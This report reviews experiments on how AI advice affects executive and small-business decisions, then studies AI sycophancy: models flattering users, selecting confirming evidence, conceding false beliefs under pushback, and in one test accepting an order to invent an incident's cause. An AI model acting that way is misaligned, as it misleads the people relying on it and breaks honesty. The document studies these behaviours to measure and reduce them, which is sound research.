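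People sometimes perform worse with a model's help. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested 758 knowledge workers on realistic tasks developed with Boston Consulting Group. AI assistance improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed equally difficult. McGlauflin (2023) reports that a 30-minute training session on ChatGPT increased the decline in performance on a business problem because people became overconfident.

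### How to set up the trial

To measure how much a model improves decisions, researchers need to randomly assign access to it among comparable decision-makers. For example, they could give 600 manufacturing executives the same file on a company that must choose between building a factory, acquiring another company and launching a new product. Each executive would first write down a choice and a sales forecast. A random half would then consult the model, while the others spent the same time on a fixed alternative, such as a discussion with two colleagues. Everyone would then answer again.

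Everyone in the comparison group must have the same alternative to the model. If some executives called a consultant and others did nothing, the researchers couldn't tell which alternative the model had outperformed. They would score forecasts against real results, or have experts grade the choices without knowing who had used the model. Comparing each person's first and final answers would show who changed their mind for the better.

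### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

The best-known experiment on executives found that consulting ChatGPT made them worse at forecasting. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure. Participants saw a chart of recent prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some, chosen at random, then consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone, while the rest discussed the share in small groups without AI. Everyone then forecast again.

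The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and the discussion group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion group's revised forecasts were more accurate. People who used ChatGPT also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is weak because some people may have copied a precise figure from the chatbot.

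The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT made these executives more optimistic than discussion did. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone was forecasting the same number. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the same shift towards optimism would have made the ChatGPT group's forecasts look more accurate. Adding more executives would not solve this. The researchers would need forecasts for many shares over many months, since shares often rise and fall together within a month.

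The experiment also had no group that worked without help. People may revise a forecast just because they are asked for it twice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the $7.31 gap came from ChatGPT and how much from discussion. Discussion helps because hearing other forecasts pulls extreme ones towards the middle and cancels out some individual errors, but a model's errors do not cancel out if it gives everyone similar advice.

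Most companies would let executives who use a chatbot keep talking to each other. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with discussion, but their experiment had no group that did both. The version of ChatGPT they used also lacked live market data. A current model that can search the news might give different advice, so the result is a reason to test one but doesn't show that it would fail.

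### Considering more factors

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) studied how a model changes people's reasoning. They recruited 410 people online who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, and analysed the answers of 348 after exclusions. Participants watched Kickstarter videos for two start-ups, listed each one's strengths and weaknesses, and chose the one they expected to do better. The start-up selling a water-filter bottle had succeeded, and the one selling a charging and storage device for power sockets had failed. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants a chatbot running on GPT-4o (November 2024). Separately, they randomly chose half of all participants to have only three minutes to assess each start-up.

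Without a time limit, people with the chatbot considered an average of 9.4 kinds of factor, compared with 4.1 for people without it. They thought more about costs, competitors and operations, and less exclusively about customers. But the chatbot had no statistically significant effect on whether people picked the right start-up, with or without a time limit. Without the limit, 66% of people with the chatbot picked the right one, compared with 62% of people without it. With the limit, the figures were 65% and 54%. People with the chatbot also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their decisions.

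The researchers conclude in the abstract that the chatbot did not significantly change foresight, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 18 percentage points without the time limit, and from −4 to 25 with it. The researchers had planned for an effect of half a standard deviation, which here means about 24 more people in every 100 choosing correctly, a gain few advisers of any kind could achieve.

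As with Nvidia, everyone answered the same question, so the result might depend on the two start-ups. When the researchers repeated the task with a milk frother and an electric wagon, the chatbot significantly improved choices under time pressure. Another weakness is that the main experiment excluded 37% of participants in the time-limited chatbot group, compared with under 8% in the other groups. Many of those excluded had probably struggled to use the chatbot in time. Including them lowers that group's success rate from 65% to 61%.

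The chatbot's instructions also covered only one start-up at a time and restricted it to information from the video. It gave ten pros and ten cons when someone asked for them but never compared the two start-ups, so it worked more like a checklist than an adviser. In the earlier Kickstarter test of models alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared projects directly and put 79% of pairs in the right order. An assistant that gave its own ranking and reasons might have helped people more, or it might have led them to stop thinking for themselves.

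### Changing the tool without changing the model

The same model can have different effects in different tools. For *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2024 with 976 managers recruited online. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, and estimated its chance of success. They then revised the plan without AI, with an ordinary GPT-4o chat, or with Aristotle, a specialised tool that also ran on GPT-4o.

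One part of Aristotle routed each message, a second drafted theories of how the business would create value, and a third explained and coached. Both versions appeared in the chat window as Aristotle, so participants could not tell which one they had. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision without knowing who had received help.

| Outcome | Ordinary chat | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
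| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' rating of quality, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

*Effects on the change between first and revised plans, compared with revising alone. The specialised tool's effects on the two expert ratings could be chance.*

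Both tools made managers more optimistic, but only the ordinary chat also improved the experts' ratings. More confidence is reasonable when a plan has improved, so a trial needs to measure both confidence and quality. A company that only asked managers how they felt about their plans would have preferred the specialised tool.

The specialised tool seemed to help the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, raising quality by 0.42 points (p = 0.046). According to the paper's abstract, these managers improved "without confidence inflation", but their confidence rose by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Among the 113 people with doctorates, the tool raised estimates of success by 8.4 points with no detectable gain in quality. About 64% of those who used it sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used the ordinary chat. These tool users with doctorates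 may have handed over the task instead of working on it, but the groups are small and the researchers describe the experiment as exploratory.

Camuffo and colleagues deliberately tested a simplified version of a ten-part system on a fairly easy problem, so the result does not show that specialised tools are worse in general. The experts also judged only written plans, so testing whether advice improves the business itself requires a field experiment.

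### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured how AI advice affected the profits and revenues of 640 small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms, food stalls and cybercafes. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the other 318 to receive standard business training guides.

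The guides gave both groups a reason to think about their businesses. They also made it less likely that only the AI group would report good results to please the researchers, which was a risk because owners reported their own profits and knew what help they had. The researchers surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times after it began, and 97% completed every survey. The researchers combined weekly and monthly profits and revenues into one measure.

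The assistant's estimated average effect on performance was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial therefore did not detect an average effect, but it could have missed a valuable one, since 0.16 standard deviations of monthly profit is about 17% of the comparison group's average.

The assistant's effect differed significantly between owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial and those above it (p = 0.013). Owners below the median did worse with the assistant by 0.09 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.15), or nearly 10% of their profits or revenue. Owners above the median did better by 0.19 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. The interval for the gain includes zero, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the loss.

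In February 2024 the researchers suggested that this difference arose because weaker performers had asked for help with harder problems. The version later published in *Management Science* instead attributes it to which advice owners chose to follow, because weaker and stronger performers had asked similar questions and received similar answers. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices, while stronger ones found changes that suited their business. One owner added gaming accessories to a cybercafe, and another used the assistant to plan for power cuts.

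The data support only part of this account. Otis and colleagues report that the assistant raised the share of weaker performers who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41% to 53%, but the share was already 55% among stronger performers without the assistant. Discounts and advertising are therefore not specific to weaker businesses, though a shop with healthy margins may be able to afford a price cut that would ruin a shop with thin ones. The researchers did not randomise which advice people followed, so they could not test directly whether these choices caused the losses.

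Before the trial, the researchers told owners that the assistant could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to use. This general warning did not prevent the harm, and such warnings do not help people who cannot tell which suggestions are bad.

### When gains and losses cancel out

Suppose a company tests a model on executives who each make one decision with a known right answer. Half the executives are stronger decision-makers and half are weaker.

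| Executives | Right without the model | Right with the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Weaker half | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 0 |

*Invented figures.*

The model improves the stronger half's decisions and harms the weaker half's, so the company would gain by giving it only to the stronger half. A tester who looks only at the bottom row will miss this and conclude that the model makes no difference, and a larger trial will make that conclusion look more certain.

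To detect this, the tester must measure the executives' skill before anyone receives the model. The tester cannot divide them using results from after the trial begins, because using the model may have changed which half an executive falls into. The tester should then randomise access separately within each half, so that the groups with and without the model contain equal numbers of strong decision-makers.

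The sample must also be large enough to compare the two halves. In this example, the model's effect differs by 20 points between them, and a study needs about 680 executives to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Showing separately that the model harms the weaker half requires about 770 weaker executives, or 1,540 executives in all, because the effect within that half is only 10 points.

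Finally, the tester should record in advance which way of dividing the executives matters. If the model had no effect on anyone and the tester checked 20 unrelated divisions, there would be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant difference. Before their trial, Otis and colleagues registered divisions by past performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only the division by past performance showed a difference. Correcting for the three tests raised its p-value from 0.01 to 0.03, which is still fairly good evidence.

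### Knowing where to use AI

The Kenyan owners had to choose what to do with the advice they received. A later trial tested whether firms with AI tools know which problems to use them on. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) call this the "mapping problem", the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm.

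*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received frontier models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

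The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for workers did not change.

Both groups had the same AI tools, so the figure of 1.9 measures the effect of learning where to use AI, not the effect of having access to it. Measuring the effect of access would require a third group without the tools. The case studies may also have taught founders things about organising a company that would have helped them without AI, so some of the extra revenue may not have come from better use of the models.

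The average also does not describe a typical start-up, because revenue gains were largest among firms at or above the 90th percentile. Suppose 90 of 100 start-ups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $10,000 each, for an average of $1,900. If the case studies raised revenue only for the top ten, to $27,100 each, the average would be 1.9 times as high even though the other 90 gained nothing. A founder deciding whether to take the course would need to know the effect on similar firms as well as the average.

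The programme lasted ten weeks, which is long enough for a young start-up to change its whole way of working, but a large manufacturer with factories, contracts and departments would probably take much longer. Still, the trial suggests that companies that see little benefit from giving staff a chatbot may be asking it about the wrong parts of the business.

### A trial on real executive decisions

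None of these experiments tested an experienced leader using a current model on a large, real decision, which is the case that matters most to the chief executive. The Nvidia experiment included executives, but they made a forecast that no company depended on. The Kenyan and INSEAD trials measured real businesses, but most were small or young. The Kenyan trial and the two online experiments also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much older than the models on sale in December 2026.

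A new trial would first have to deal with executives who already use AI. Suppose 70% of the comparison group consult a chatbot on their own, and 95% of the group offered one do so. The offer changes the behaviour of 25% of people, so the measured effect is a quarter of the effect of using the model, and detecting it takes 16 times as many participants as it would if the offer changed everyone's behaviour. Researchers could instead randomise access to something executives do not already have, such as a model connected to the company's accounts, sales records and plans. Both groups would keep their usual colleagues and consultants, so the trial would measure what the model adds to those people's advice.

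Profit would be a poor main outcome because monthly profit in the Kenyan comparison group varied so much that detecting a 10% gain from one survey per firm would take about 1,900 firms in each group. Researchers could instead ask participants to forecast results that arrive sooner, such as the factory's construction cost, opening date and first-year sales. Researchers would also need to ask how those results would differ under another choice. Experts could then judge the participants' reasoning without knowing who had used the model.

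If executives make the right judgement 60% of the time and the model raises this to 70%, researchers need about 350 independent judgements per group to detect the gain reliably. Asking each executive for ten judgements would reduce the number of people needed, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need more judgements in total. With a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 670 per group, from 67 executives. The judgements should come from many industries and different months, so that one recession or boom does not determine the result, as one share price did in the Nvidia experiment.

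For each decision, the researchers should record the executive's first view, the model's advice and the final choice. They could then calculate how much of the good and bad advice executives accepted. If the model was often wrong, the company needs a better model, but if executives rejected its correct advice, a better model might not help. Researchers could later give a newer model the same files and check whether its advice was better, as long as web search was off and its training data ended before the results were known. They would need another trial to learn whether executives would follow that advice.

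## Measuring how sycophancy changes decisions

A chief executive who asks a model about the factory often reveals which answer they want, perhaps by describing the project enthusiastically. If the model then favours the factory, one conversation is rarely enough to tell whether it is deferring to the chief executive, because the factory may be the best choice.

### How sycophancy arises

Much of a model's sycophancy probably comes from post-training. Developers ask people to rate or compare a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce replies like those rated highly. If raters give slightly higher marks to replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even if nobody intended it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists this as one of several likely causes. A model may also treat a request for help with an idea as a request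 to confirm it, or favour examples that fit what the user has already said because it learned to write text that follows smoothly from what came before. Batista and Griffiths leave open how much each cause contributes.

Stored information about the user can increase sycophancy. Researchers at Penn State and MIT observed 38 people using a chatbot in daily life for two weeks. They report that personalisation during long conversations can make a chatbot more likely to agree with users or mirror their views.

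Sycophancy takes several forms, and a test for one can miss the others:

- The model agrees with a false statement, such as a claim that no rival plans to expand.
- It praises a poor plan, such as a factory that would need twice the likely demand to break even.
- It accepts a flawed instruction, such as an order to plan for full output with half the necessary staff.
- It selects evidence that fits the user's idea, for example by giving four reasons to build and only one not to.

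Selective evidence is the hardest form to notice, because every statement in the reply may be true.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose the chief executive gives the factory plan a 60% chance of being good. A candid adviser endorses 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change in a probability after new evidence, an endorsement from this adviser raises the chance to:

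(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%

An adviser who endorses every plan gives no evidence that a particular plan is good, so a chief executive's estimate that it is good should stay at 60%. An executive who mistakes this adviser for a candid one will instead raise the estimate to 80%. If the executive asks again and treats the second endorsement as independent, the estimate rises to 0.64 / 0.70, or about 91%, although the plan is no better. Even a candid model's second endorsement would usually justify less than 91%, because a model asked twice tends to repeat its mistakes.

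The flatterer also never warns the chief executive about a bad plan. Out of 100 plans, 40 are bad, and the flatterer endorses all 40 while the candid adviser endorses 12. When the candid adviser declines to endorse a plan, the chance that it is good falls from 60% to 30%.

Most real models are probably somewhere in between. Suppose one endorses 95% of good plans and 75% of bad ones. Its endorsement should raise a user's confidence that a plan is good only from 60% to 66%, but its rare refusal to endorse should lower that confidence to 23%, further than a refusal by the candid adviser would. A user who knows how readily the model endorses bad plans can therefore discount its praise and take its criticism seriously. Users become falsely confident when they underestimate this tendency.

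Batista and Griffiths apply the same reasoning to selective evidence. An unbiased source ignores the user's theory and supplies examples of how the world works, so a rational user who sees enough of them will approach the truth. A sycophantic source supplies examples that the user's theory would predict. If the user mistakes these for unbiased examples, each one seems to confirm the theory. The average belief across many users with different theories stays where it started, but each user becomes surer of the theory they proposed.

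United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another mathematical model with a similar result, in which even a perfectly rational person, with no bias or wishful thinking, can become increasingly overconfident in a hunch when an AI keeps validating it.

### A game of hidden rules

Batista and Griffiths used GPT-5.1 to test their account on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two.

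The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

*Confidence is in points, from the first round to the third.*

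People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). A fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time. Ordinary GPT-5.1 therefore did no better than versions the researchers had made sycophantic on purpose.

More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, but too few to explain a gap this large. The bigger limitation is the game itself, because when the true rule is broader than the user's guess, examples that fit the guess can never reveal the mistake. In a game where the guess was too broad, the same examples could have been informative. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so the fivefold gap is between two ways of supplying evidence. It does not show how much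 worse people did with GPT-5.1 than they would have done alone.

A strategic decision can resemble the game. If the chief executive believes that only large customers will buy from the new factory, a model that supplies ten examples of large customers will strengthen that belief without showing that small customers would buy too.

### Flattery in conflicts and politics

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They also approved in 51% of cases from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The forum comparison makes people look stricter than they are, because the researchers chose only cases where the forum had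 ruled against the writer. Another group of people would probably have sided with some of these writers, although the researchers report similar results with other human judges.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the disapproving one. Across the experiments, the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

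People trusted the flattering model more, rated its replies 9% to 15% better, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. A developer that trains on such ratings would make its model more sycophantic, and a company that chooses an adviser by asking executives which one they liked could end up with a sycophantic one.

None of these experiments had a neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how the effects of flattery and disapproval differ, but not whether flattery made people more self-righteous than no advice would have, or whether disapproval made them less so.

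*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. Its three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to affirm people's political views and others to question them, while the control group in the first experiment talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

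Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts. The change in attitudes came from the facts, and people's enjoyment came from the validation. Removing compliments from a model's replies may therefore make it sound more serious without making its advice less sycophantic.

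### When sycophantic advice still helps

These experiments mostly used models instructed to flatter, and ordinary models may do less harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after chatting with a version instructed to make them confident in their leaning.

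The ordinary models were sycophantic, in that about 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended closer together after using these models than people who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. If they had taken the considerations at face value, the gap between them should have been wider. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% had expected a wider gap.

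Errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations on the decisions with a correct answer, so the two groups were not just converging on a wrong one. The advice apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh its slant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount their praise, like the well-informed user in the Bayes example. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation.

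With the more sycophantic version, however, supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. The ordinary models improved decisions compared with no advice, but perhaps by less than a more candid model would have. An uplift trial without a candid version would not detect this difference.

Users also rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be chance. These results are compatible with the preference for sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found, because that study compared a sycophantic model with one that disapproved. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide.

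This experiment involved small sums and three-minute chats. A chief executive who has promoted the factory for a year has more to lose by changing course and may be less willing to discount the model's agreement.

### Flawed instructions from managers

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on business scenarios with flawed instructions. One scenario defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. In another, the company had to move half its bottle customers to tubes while selling as many bottles as before. In a third, the model was told to invent the cause of an incident to meet a client's deadline.

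Claude challenged all three instructions and DeepSeek accepted all three. When told to invent a cause, DeepSeek also recommended firing an entire night shift. GPT-5.1 and Gemini accepted the target of 100 users but refused to invent the cause. Gemini also challenged the bottle order. GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem with the order, then tried to comply by redefining the goals.

With one scenario for each type of flaw, the experiment produced only 12 verdicts, too few to rank the models. It also can't distinguish sycophancy from poor understanding. A model that accepts the target of 100 users may be deferring to the manager, or may not have noticed that the target is absurd. Researchers could check by asking the same model, in a new conversation, whether such a target makes sense. If it spots the problem there but accepts the target from a manager, deference is the better explanation.

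In a separate part of the study, the researchers had Gemini answer clear and ambiguous versions of 30 scenarios. Its recommendations seemed equally practical for both, even though the reasoning was weaker for the ambiguous versions. A manager therefore can't take a confident action plan as a sign that the model understood the problem.

### The reversed-preference test

A company can measure how far a model's advice depends on the user's wishes by changing only the wishes:

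1. Collect decisions with known answers, such as forecasts that events have since settled or choices in a simulation.
2. Write two versions of each, identical except that the user leans towards option A in one and option B in the other.
3. Submit every version in a new conversation, with the order of the options varied at random.
4. Count how often the recommendation follows the user's preference, and how often it goes against it.
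5. Score all the recommendations against the known answers.

If the model recommends the same option in both versions, the stated preference made no difference. If its recommendation changes, it either followed the user both times or opposed the user both times. The model's net following is the share of decisions where it followed the user minus the share where it opposed the user.

| Model | Right in both versions | Wrong in both | Follows the user | Opposes the user | Net following | Accuracy |
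|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 60 | 15 | 22 | 3 | +19 | 72.5% |
| Complete flatterer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | +100 | 50% |
| Contrarian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 50% |

*Invented results for 100 decisions, each with two options.*

If the company only counted how often a model agreed with its user, the contrarian, which is trained to disagree with everyone, would get a perfect score. Yet its advice depends on the user's preference as much as the flatterer's does, and is no more accurate. The company can detect the contrarian by measuring net following, but a model that always recommended the first option would still score zero on that measure. Only the accuracy score would show that this model's advice was worthless.

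Subtracting the opposing cases also removes some noise, because a model that answers at random will follow and oppose the user about equally often. With 100 decisions, the standard error for the mildly sycophantic model is 4.6 points, so its net following could be between about 10 and 28 points.

A user's preference can also be evidence. If an experienced chief executive favours the factory, a sensible adviser might give that some weight. To separate this from flattery, the company could add a version in which another executive with the same experience holds the same view. If the model gives the view more weight when it is the user's, it is deferring to the user, since the experience is the same in both versions.

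The test detects only advice that changes with the user. A model that makes everyone more optimistic, as ChatGPT did in the Nvidia experiment, would show no net following, though its advice might be less accurate.

When a decision has no known answer, testers can count the arguments a model gives for and against the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 30 decisions, with both leanings, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, every model gave more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. The researchers found no trend toward more or less one-sided answers since 2024.

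### How 2026 models respond to pushback

A user may also reveal a preference by objecting to the answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models on 240 short moral dilemmas. After a model gave its verdict, the user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the verdict without offering another. In the control condition, the model answered again without the user having objected.

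| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

*Increase in changed verdicts compared with no objection, in percentage points, for a fairly confident opinion and a mildly worded question.*

The models' rankings on the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. A buyer who tested only one kind could pick a model that easily gives in to the other kind.

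Models also deferred to opposing opinions much more on close questions. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied between attempts than on questions where it always gave the same verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 91.7 points more often on the ten dilemmas where it was least consistent. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts on any dilemma. Because strategic decisions are often close, an average over mostly easy questions could understate how much a model defers to a chief executive.

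A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to check whether models moved towards the truth. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one, often after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 16 points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. A test of pushback should therefore challenge the model both when it is right and when it is wrong.

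Models become more likely to give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI played a mistaken user who kept raising new arguments for up to 25 turns. The researchers recorded when each of four commercial models first asserted the user's false belief as its own.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
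|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

*Share of 100 questions of each type on which the model gave way. For false facts, this includes between two and eight questions that it got wrong from the start.*

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, which could have affected its score. Its verdicts matched a human's in 88 of 100 sampled cases. Among models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with weakening a model's position.

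Few executives will argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, but those most attached to a plan are the most likely to do so. The model's first answer, given before the user has stated a preference, is probably the best evidence of what it would advise anyone. Executives should save that answer and give weight to later changes in the advice only if the model cites a new fact or finds an error.

### Campaign drafts and voters

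Sycophancy can undo the benefit of using a model to choose campaign messages. In the earlier example, a fairly good predictor gained the tram campaign 0.77 points when it chose among ten drafts. If the manager reveals a favourite and the model always ranks it first, the campaign gets only the manager's judgement, which would gain just 0.31 points if the manager is a poor judge. The manager may also take the ranking as independent confirmation and cancel the survey that would have exposed the mistake.

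Equal praise for every draft would do less damage, because the ranking would stay the same. The campaign can make favouritism less likely by removing the writers' names, submitting all the drafts together and asking for a ranking. It can then repeat the request several times, naming a different draft as the manager's favourite each time. If the named draft rises in the ranking each time, the manager should not use the model's scores.

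With voters, sycophancy can strengthen the view the campaign wants to change. Suppose an opponent of the tram says it will ruin local shops, and the chatbot agrees and adds two examples of shops that closed during construction. The voter may enjoy the conversation and leave more opposed than before. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, so giving voters facts that support their side is probably riskier than acknowledging their concern.

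The same risk applies when voters ask an ordinary assistant about a ballot measure. A tester could ask about the tram once as a voter leaning towards yes and once as one leaning towards no, then compare the facts in the two replies. If each reply mostly gives facts that support the voter's leaning, the assistant could harden opinions on both sides without changing average support.

### Whether agreement earns trust

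One defence of sycophancy is that people ignore or stop consulting advisers they dislike, so a model may need to agree on small points to prevent mistakes on important ones. The experiments give this some support, since people trusted the flattering models more and saw the disagreeable ones as biased.

But agreement also removes some of the advice that would have helped. In the earlier example, a chief executive who followed the model in half of their disagreements made 7.5 more right decisions per 100. Suppose a more agreeable model gives in on a third of these disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. The chief executive would then have to follow it in 75% of the remaining disagreements to gain as much. The 6% to 9% rise in trust that Cheng and colleagues found seems unlikely to produce such a large change.

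Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that praise makes criticism easier to accept. Opposing arguments and objective facts did not have a larger effect when the model also gave more supporting arguments. This evidence is only correlational because they did not randomise the mix of arguments within a conversation. Disagreeable chatbots also made political attitudes less extreme even though people considered them biased, so criticism can work without much trust, at least in a brief conversation.

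A model can also be friendly without agreeing. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues randomised warmth separately from approval, and a warm tone made no significant difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. A developer could therefore keep the warmth and train the model to give the same recommendation whatever the user prefers. A company could test whether candour drives people away by randomly giving executives a warm, candid model or a warm, agreeable one for several months, then comparing how often they consulted it and how many of their forecasts were right.

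## Finding out why a model persuades weakly

Suppose the tram chatbot raises support by only one point, although similar chatbots have raised support for other policies by ten points. The campaign cannot tell from this result alone whether a better model would help, because the chatbot may argue badly or voters may have made up their minds about the tram years ago. The campaign needs to check each possible cause separately.

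| Possible cause | Check | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot argue well | Change its instructions or training and test again | A more capable model |
| It refuses or hedges | Count refusals and code the transcripts | New instructions or a different model |
| It gives in to the voter | Code the transcripts for concessions | Training against sycophancy |
| Voters do not believe it | Randomise what voters hear about the source | A sender they trust |
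| Voters' views are fixed | Compare with other issues and with a human persuader | Talking to other voters |

### Reading the conversations

The easiest check is the compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model agrees to argue its side. A model that moves opinions by 10 points when it argues but refuses in 30% of conversations has an average effect of about 7 points. When Chen and colleagues compared seven models, every model complied in every conversation in August 2025. In November, the only exception was a conversation in which Claude declined to persuade the participant and discussed both sides instead. Refusals therefore explain almost none of the differences between the models, and they cannot explain why Grok 4 ranked low.

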